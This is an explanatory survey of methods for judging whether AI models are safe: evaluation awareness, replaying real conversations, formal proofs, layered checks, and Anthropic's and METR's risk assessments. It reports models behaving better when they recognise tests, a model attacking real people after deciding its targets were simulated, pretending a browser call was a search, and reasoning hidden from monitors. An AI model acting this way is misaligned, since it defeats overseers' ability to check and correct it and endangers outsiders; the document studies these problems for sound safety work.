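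The error can also go the other way. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

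Evaluators therefore cannot correct a test result by a standard amount to account for a model's awareness of being tested. In AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI would not conclude that they never would in real use, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that awareness of the tests had affected the models' behaviour.

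Repeating the same tests would not solve this. A model gives the same output for the same input, but the signs that reveal a test are part of the input, so a model can behave perfectly in a million recognisable tests and differently when those signs are absent.

### Testing on real conversations

The natural reply is to build the test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI reported doing this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a particular user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. After release, the researchers ran the same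 graders on the new model's real conversations to check their forecasts. A bank could similarly run last year's applications through the model it plans to use next year.

The replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests. The researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify each conversation as real or an evaluation. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as evaluations, depending on the test, but only 5.12% of replayed conversations. They gave the same label to 5.38% of real ones, often because a user was informally testing the model or asking for help with a school assignment. In its written reasoning, the model being tested discussed how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of conventional alignment tests, 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones.

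For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble, got 7 of 13 right. However, replay did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Replay was more accurate than that forecast for 11 of the 20 types, and its average score was no better. It had a clearer advantage where rates had changed substantially, which is when developers most need a warning.

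Its worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If those rates applied to all 2.5 billion messages a day ChatGPT received in mid-2025, the predicted rate would mean about 42,500 cases a day and the actual rate about 880,000.

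Most of the large errors arose because the replay system did not exactly match the live one. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy. The result also suggests that changes in what people asked between these releases caused less error than one might have feared, although a model with new abilities could attract very different requests.

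Replay is harder for agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate those systems' responses, using some 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

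Outsiders do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Public data is therefore good enough for a rough independent check, but the company selling a widely used model still has the best evidence about it. Even OpenAI's main sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use through outside software.

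Replay also cannot find a failure that the chosen conversations do not trigger. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes the method as representative of risks above a certain prevalence in current use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling dangerous situations and correcting the estimate, which works only if people know which situations to oversample. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only after release, and describes using models to look for them in users' responses.

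## The view that only a proof covering every input is enough

A model that behaved well in a million replayed conversations could still fail in the next one. Some researchers therefore think developers should have to prove mathematically that a powerful AI system is safe before they release it.

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose the bank scores applicants with a simple formula that subtracts 15 points for each missed payment. Anyone can see from the formula that an extra missed payment will never raise any applicant's score, so it does not matter whether next year's applicants resemble last year's. It also would not matter if a model could recognise a test, because this kind of proof covers every input, whether or not it looks like a test. If a failure cannot happen on any input, it will not happen however many instances are running.

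### The argument for requiring proof

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). They assume an adversary, which could be a malicious person or the AI itself. A sufficiently capable adversary may well find a weakness that every tester missed, but no adversary, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

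Even proofs that are very hard to find are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust write a program and the proof that the program is safe, so long as the AI does not write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful computer chips and dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesisers, to run only programs that come with such proofs.

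Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks directly, because the networks' workings look far too messy. They think neural networks are powerful because they learn well. Training can adjust millions of weights at once to reduce errors, whereas nobody can improve an ordinary program that way. This advantage is gone once training is over, so they propose using mechanistic interpretability to find out what algorithm a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code, and proving that the code is safe. The bank would then run the program its analysts had extracted instead of the neural network.

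### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that testers examined ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. It also compares AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood structures better.

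The proof about missed payments covers only the formula's inputs and outputs, but a regulator may care more about what happens to the borrowers. Dalrymple and colleagues think a guarantee about such effects needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, such as how a loan of a given size changes a household's finances. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, for instance that fewer than one borrower in a thousand loses a home because of the loan. The verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

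The certificate can set a proven upper limit on the probability of failure rather than rule out failure completely. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, automated attempts to provoke failures at level 4, and a proven limit of this kind at level 9. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where testers know how much of the range of possible inputs they have not covered.

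A guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model. Suppose the bank proves that its system is safe in the model for *n* steps, and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system is safe in the real world for all *n* steps is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

### Why nobody can try every input

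Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that any safe system must have a proof of its safety. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which every statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. But the proof may be far too long to be useful. Running a program on every possible input and checking each result would count as a proof, but for a language model this could not finish in practice.

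The number of possible inputs is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the input's length in tokens. A toy model that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible 100-token prompts. A computer checking a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

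Real prompts are often much longer than 100 tokens, and faster computers would make no practical difference. A usable proof has to cover enormous numbers of inputs at once, as the proof about missed payments does. To write one, people need to know something about how the model works.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote proofs of this kind for a toy task. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They used four numbers because that was the longest list for which they could feasibly try every input. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of lists.

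The researchers then worked out how the models did it. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each token in the input contributes to the output. In these models, the order of the numbers made almost no difference, and each number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. The models then copied the number that received the most attention. Given the list 12, 50, 31, 7, a model attends almost entirely to the 50 and outputs 50.

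Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a number, *b*, from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the model's true accuracy is at least *b*, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by how much computing the program needs. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

Attention takes a weighted average, so a shorter proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. In the earlier example of 12, 50, 31, 7, the model must be right if it is right on every simpler list made from these numbers that still has 50 as its largest and 7 at the end. Checking the simpler lists, and assuming the worst about their order, takes about 34 million operations. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

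Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the model does as badly on the whole group as on its worst member. This takes about 2 million operations and guarantees 70.2% accuracy. The guarantee would be only 34.9% without a trick for adding two quantities that depend on the same number. Without it, the proof assumes that both quantities take their worst values together, even if no single number produces both. Knowing which quantity varies more with the shared number lets the researchers avoid much of this pessimism with roughly the same amount of computation.

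Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and checked the approach on another 604 models trained on lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation was more faithful to the model. The number *b* can therefore be used to grade the explanation, and a false one would get a poor grade even if people found it convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging whether an explanation is accurate and simple.

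This is the clearest example so far of an explanation becoming a guarantee, but the guarantee is loose. The models were wrong on about 0.08% of lists, while the proof guarantees only 95.3% accuracy, which allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, nearly 60 times as high. A proof that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would need almost no gap between the proven and actual error rates. The guarantee is also an average over all possible lists, each equally likely. The method works for other mixes of inputs, but someone has to specify the mix, as with a test.

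Noise is the main obstacle to doing this for larger models, because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In these models, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all the variation in attention and is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the model computes attention by multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the most damaging way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. A large language model has many layers in which the assumed errors could grow.

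People also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activity in several layers with a single set of features. The researchers tried it on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. They obtained a meaningful guarantee for a single layer of one type but none for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the combined strength of the features there. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 80% but made its description of the model's activity about 20% less accurate.

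### Verified explanations of small networks

Most recent work on verified explanations aims to prove that an explanation remains true when the input changes slightly, which is a narrower goal than proving that the model performs well.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in small image-recognition networks. They removed one component at a time, and put it back if, without it, the circuit's output was no longer close to the full network's. Researchers usually check this on a sample of images. Hadad and colleagues instead fed the same input to the circuit and the full network, and used a verifier to prove that the two outputs could not differ by more than a set amount for any image close enough to the original images. For a standard set of small photographs, this took about 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took a quarter of a second.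 However, only 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling were faithful to the network on all the nearby images. On another dataset, the figure was 9.5%.

Others verify explanations of single decisions. They look for a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the same answer under any small change to the other pixels. This is like an anchor with a proof instead of a 95% success rate, though it covers only small changes. A single query to a verifier can take exponentially long in the worst case, so verifiers often run out of time.

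*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) gives the example of a network with about 230,000 on-off units that reads handwritten digits. The standard method includes every pixel the verifier could not resolve in the explanation, which then covers so much of the image that it means little. De Palma and colleagues put the unresolved pixels in a separate category, and the remaining pixels show how one digit could turn into another. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose logic solver to explain deeper networks than earlier logic-based methods could, but the resulting explanations are still large and complex.

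Proof is much easier for some kinds of model. A neural additive model has a small separate network for each input and adds up the results, so the bank could draw one curve for income, another for debts and so on. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the smallest set of inputs for which holding them fixed guarantees that small changes in the rest won't alter the decision. After some preparation, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but for an ordinary network it can grow exponentially. With 20 inputs, that could mean about five queries instead of about a million.

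Such models still need the proof, even though people can look at every curve. Using a FICO credit dataset, Bassan and colleagues show that someone reading the curves might think one fact about the applicant settled a favourable decision, when a small change to either of two other facts could reverse it.

### Proofs about language models

Researchers have proved much less about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms only for inputs close to a single input, and tests one practical use on an artificial model with 1,218 weights. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated range, but does not try to verify language models in general.

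Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the features that researchers use to explain real language models. These features often come from a second network trained to imitate part of the model, so the explanation may be wrong where the imitation is poor. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen referred to the biological sense of "culture". After a small rewording, they referred to workplace culture, and a monitor relying on them would have let the request through. In tests on five families of small models, replacing a single word with a synonym changed many of the 20 most active features. In each model's worst layer, the two versions shared between 27% and 70% of the features that appeared in either.

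Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far the imitation could depart from the original when someone replaced words with synonyms. By training the second network with these proofs in mind, they reduced the limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived the replacements. GPT-2's own sensitivity may partly explain this, since it predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word replacements. All these proofs cover one layer at a time, because the verifiers cannot yet handle the whole of GPT-2.

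Researchers can prove things about much larger models by considering one prompt at a time. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete answer gives the exact probability of that answer. Their program, also called BEAVER, builds a tree of possible answers by repeatedly extending the most probable unfinished one, and automatically checks each finished answer. Suppose that answers with a total probability of 60% have passed the check and answers with a total probability of 25% have failed. The other 15% is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 60% and 75%. Further searching narrows the range.

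Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights, checking for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. It identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled answers, and used less computing. But each proof covers only one prompt and is only as reliable as the automatic check. To reach conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues have to sample them, so the result is statistical. They are 95% confident that at least 42% of the hostile contexts in the collection they sampled were risky, for every task and model.

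None of these projects has proved that a useful property holds for every prompt a frontier model (one of the most capable available) might receive. Such a proof still looks distant because verifiers cannot handle an entire language model from 2019. Hadad and colleagues expect verifiers to keep improving, but describe them as limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Whether anyone can specify harm or model the world

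Even a perfect verifier would need a specification to check the model against. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Somebody would have to define harm mathematically, and whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would mean finding out what it believes. A measurable substitute for harm is easier to specify, but it may stop matching real harm once a capable system starts optimising for the substitute.

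The world is also hard to model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys research on models that predict the consequences of an AI system's actions, and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make them safe. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or plans can still lead to unsafe decisions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and warns that a proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised".

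Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty. For example, it can allow for a range of human behaviour, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe whatever people do within that range. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, the world must be predictable enough to model. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

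These replies are reasonable, but they leave much of the difficulty unresolved. The more kinds of behaviour a world model allows for, the fewer systems people will be able to prove safe. An AI might also predict the world well without giving people a model they can check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI systems that build a formally checkable model as they learn, but this is a research programme rather than a finished method. Testing also relies on assumptions, but often fewer. A bank that counts defaults among real borrowers, for example, does not have to model why people default.

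### Proving narrower things, and proving them faster

Another reply is to prove something more modest. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with proofs that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. These proofs concern the equipment around an AI model rather than the model itself. The bank could prove that its payment software never sends more than £10,000 without a manager's approval, whatever the model requests. The proof would hold for a million instances without anyone having to explain the model.

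A proof covering every input is useful when harm requires an action that software can block. It would not prevent a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, because no simple rule separates bad advice from good. The proof's assumptions can also fail. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

Proofs may also become much easier to produce. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro described the "gargantuan effort" people needed to write an operating system and prove its properties, but they expected AI to take over much of this work. They cited an AI system that had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. AI now writes long proofs that computers can check. Ladner and Althoff, for example, used AI to translate their own proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

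This largely answers the objection that proofs take too much human labour. But AI cannot prove a false statement, so if a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, nobody can prove that it never does. At most, someone could prove a limit on how often it happens, which depends on what people ask. AI also cannot find a short proof where none exists, and there may be none that handles the noise in large networks. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, but they would then lose the certainty that a proof provides.

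## The view that several imperfect checks must be combined

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe on every input, so developers have to rely on evidence that might be wrong. One response is to combine several kinds of evidence, which engineers call defence in depth. The bank might test its model before using it, screen the model's decisions with a second program, and let refused applicants appeal. A wrong refusal would then stand only if all three checks missed it.

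### Nanda's case against relying on one method

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for this approach in May 2025, partly in response to Amodei's essay of the previous month. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to build highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, because a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but the computation behind the words would be much harder to fake. He came to think that neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can meet the standard of reliability this argument requires.

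Nanda tentatively suggested that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He did not expect current lines of research into AI behaviour or internal activity to produce a safeguard this reliable for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Interpretability tools miss things, partly because a network can spread one concept across many neurons. Researchers also have no known correct explanations to check their own against. Nanda thinks that models contain a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits as well. Finding a circuit for deception would be important, but it is especially hard to prove that a model has none, because researchers may have missed one. Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that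 researchers' tools could not read them.

Behavioural methods have other weaknesses, such as models recognising tests, but researchers can work around some of them. For example, they can ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting the copies coordinate their answers, and look for contradictions. This would miss any lie that all the copies tell in the same way, which may well happen when they have the same weights.

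Nanda therefore recommends combining several methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. It needs so little computation that it can run on every conversation and flag suspicious ones for a slower, more accurate check. Researchers can also use interpretability to form hypotheses about why a model did something strange, then test them in other ways. An internal check is worth adding if it misses different failures from a behavioural one, even if it is no more accurate.

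### Whether 99.9% understanding would be enough

In the discussion that followed, someone replied to Nanda that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough. People could run only the part they understood and leave out the other 0.1%, along with any deception circuit hidden in it. If the understood part still worked well, they could use it for research or to oversee other models. This proposal is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extract a program from a network and run that instead. It is a clever answer to the problem of proving absence, because nobody would have to search the discarded part.

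Another participant accepted this in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain. Nanda replied that a component might carry information its label does not mention, and that many rules that make sense individually might combine in unexpected ways. But his main concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9%.

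Others argued that a much less complete understanding of the model would be enough. On one such view, a capable model that is already close to aligned will either help people align its successors or deceive them to protect its own aims, so interpretability only has to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would be easier than finding every circuit, but the measured level would also be low if the tool missed most deception. Measuring deception would not help with failures that don't involve it, such as the bank's model ignoring currencies.

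Internal methods may also deserve more weight than Nanda gave them. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers on every test, more of the same testing cannot tell them apart, so internal evidence would be necessary. Behavioural methods may also look better in research than they are in practice, because researchers often try them on models they have trained to misbehave, whereas developers put much more effort into making a commercial chatbot sound friendly. One participant pointed to probes that had detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy, but Nanda said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

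### How two interpretability teams changed course

In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They found the progress of such work, including their own, disappointing. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled one did. Models also now work through long conversations and use other software, so there is far more to explain.

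The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into features. It judged them largely by how accurately the features could reconstruct the activity, but later decided that this was a poor measure of their usefulness. Contrary to the team's expectations, classifiers built on these features mostly did not handle unfamiliar inputs better. The team now starts with a task where it can measure success and tries the simplest methods first.

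Smith and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising the tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activity and ran the tests again, the rate was about 8%.

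The result required both methods, since the internal tool suppressed the model's awareness and the behavioural test counted how often the model then misbehaved. It did not require much understanding of the model. The 8% is only a rough guide to real use, because the researchers suppressed the awareness only partly and the intervention itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour.

Some readers thought Smith and colleagues were giving up too much. One commenter on their post argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by working backwards from their uses, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially even if they never solve the whole problem. The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not say that everyone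 should stop pursuing it.

Anthropic's team gave reasons that have more to do with how models are changing. Lindsey writes that the company increasingly needs interpretability to investigate incidents and catch misbehaviour as it happens. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

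Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters for a model in mass use because developers may train it to behave well in the situations they anticipated and find that it behaves differently in others. They then depend more on checks made after training.

### The arithmetic of layers

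How much a second check adds depends on how many of the failures missed by the first check it catches. If the first check misses a fraction *m* of failures, and the second misses a fraction *c* of those, then together they miss *m* × *c* of all failures. If their errors are independent, *c* equals the second check's overall miss rate, but it is higher if both checks tend to miss the same failures.

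The table applies this to the 2,500 failures a day that a one-in-a-million fault would cause at ChatGPT's 2025 volume.

| Arrangement | Share missed | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| One check that misses 10% | 10% | 250 |
| Two such checks with independent errors | 1% | 25 |
| Two such checks, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 5% | 125 |
| One such check, plus an independent check that misses 40% | 4% | 100 |
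| Two such checks with independent errors, where the second reads only what the first flags | 19% | 475 |

A check that misses 40% of failures, but whose errors are independent of the first check's, can therefore be a better addition than one that misses 10%. This supports Nanda's argument for adding internal checks even if they are not especially accurate.

Overlap between checks also means that many more are needed for high reliability. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of failures would together miss one in a thousand, which matches Nanda's 99.9%. If the first check missed 10% and each later check missed half of the failures that got past the earlier ones, reaching 99.9% would take eight checks.

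The last arrangement in the table catches fewer failures than a single check, because a failure has to trigger both checks before anyone acts. Developers use it to reduce false alarms. Suppose each check flags 1% of harmless messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, one check would raise about 25 million false alarms. If the false alarms are independent and a message must trigger both checks, the number falls to about 250,000. Nanda's proposal to let a probe that takes little compute decide what a better monitor reads has the same drawback, so the probe has to be set to flag messages even on weak evidence.

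### Whether checks fail together in practice

Researchers could measure how often different checks miss the same faults by planting many faults in a model and recording which checks miss each one. The results might not apply to natural faults, but they would be better than assuming the checks fail independently.

Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging because the internal method exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Those tests also show how checks can fail together, since every test the model recognised as a test could miss the same fault. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic based its first account of what had happened on the same written reasoning that had misled the monitor.

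Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives another example of a common cause. The same outside partner had built all four of the misconfigured exercises. The models had an open internet connection and, as is standard for such exercises, ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released models, so two barriers that would normally have protected outsiders were missing at once.

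Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed the transcripts of the fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search followed, starting with a scan for simple signs, such as a web address. Claude read only what this scan flagged.

This search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to establish a high catch rate. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

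A layer can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest safety assessment, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anyone who multiplied miss rates during those months would have counted a check that was not fully working.

### Making the case for a real model

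Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer argues from many imperfect pieces of evidence. One section concerns the risk that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to do something that could lead to catastrophe, such as altering the results of safety research. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as they stood in July 2026.

Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across most situations would very likely have been noticed. It also argues that misalignment confined to particular contexts would probably not cause a catastrophe, partly because current models are not capable of carrying out every necessary step. It expects to catch most attempts before they do serious damage.

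This last argument relies on repetition when the harm is reversible. A misaligned model would probably try many times, often where Anthropic monitors its models, and Anthropic would probably notice at least one attempt. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Running many copies would then help the people monitoring them, because one detection could lead them to fix every copy. But if the monitor cannot detect this kind of attempt at all, it will miss all 50.

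Much of the case also depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably cannot undermine its oversight without leaving evidence. If this claim is false, a lack of evidence of misalignment is only weakly reassuring. Suppose there were a 5% chance that the claim was false, and that every other safeguard would fail if it were. Adding more safeguards of the same kind could not then bring the chance of total failure below 5%. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and more awareness of tests than it believes.

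METR reviewed this section of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that, as a best guess, the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions,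 and METR did not change its conclusions.

Giving limited capability so much weight makes sense because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan will fail whatever its aims and however poor the monitoring. This also applies to every copy, although many copies working together might manage something that one could not. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and evaluators already find it hard to show what models cannot do.

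In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had much fuller access to the company's data, again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

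Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" in the August report. It has since released Mythos 5.2, which can do more of its reasoning unseen, so the argument that models are too weak to cause a catastrophe is weakening, and developers will need stronger evidence from their other checks. That argument also never covered lesser harms, since a model far too weak to sabotage a laboratory can still give thousands of people bad medical advice.

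## Whether explaining some cases tells us about the rest

Explanations could supply some of that evidence, but only if the explained cases are a good guide to the rest. Researchers at the University of Tübingen and their colleagues have proved some of the clearest results about when this is true for local explanations, such as those from LIME and SHAP.

### Checking explanations from outside

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to make decisions and sends each customer a letter giving the reason. A consumer group that collects thousands of these letters cannot assume that the reasons describe what the model does, because a company that controls both the model and the explanation software can make an unfair model look fair.

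Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases an auditor like this would need in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They define a local explanation as a region around a case, plus a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor is a box-shaped region plus a rule that gives every case in the box the same answer. LIME and gradient methods implicitly give a small ball around the case plus a linear rule, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cutoff. SHAP does not fit the definition, because it is unclear which region its numbers describe.

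The local loss is the share of cases in the region on which the rule and the model disagree. If 200 applicants fall inside the region and the rule disagrees with the model on 10 of them, the local loss is 5%. The share of all cases that fall inside the region also matters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest such share in a set of explanations its locality, λ. A region containing only the refused applicant has no local loss, but nobody can use it to predict anyone else's decision. If a simple rule worked in a region containing everyone, the bank could use the rule instead of the model.

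To estimate the local loss, the auditor needs decisions on other cases from the same region. Among *n* random cases, about *n* × λ will fall inside a region of size λ. If each region contains 1% of applicants, 10,000 letters will include about 100 cases to compare with each explanation. If each region contains one applicant in a million, most explanations will have none.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, an auditor cannot get round this by combining weak evidence from many regions. For any auditing method, some model and set of explanations will make the method's estimate wrong at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases is roughly proportional to 1/λ. In the model they construct, seeing only a few cases from a region gives the auditor no information about whether the rule is accurate there. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of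 cases proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions determines the difficulty of the audit.

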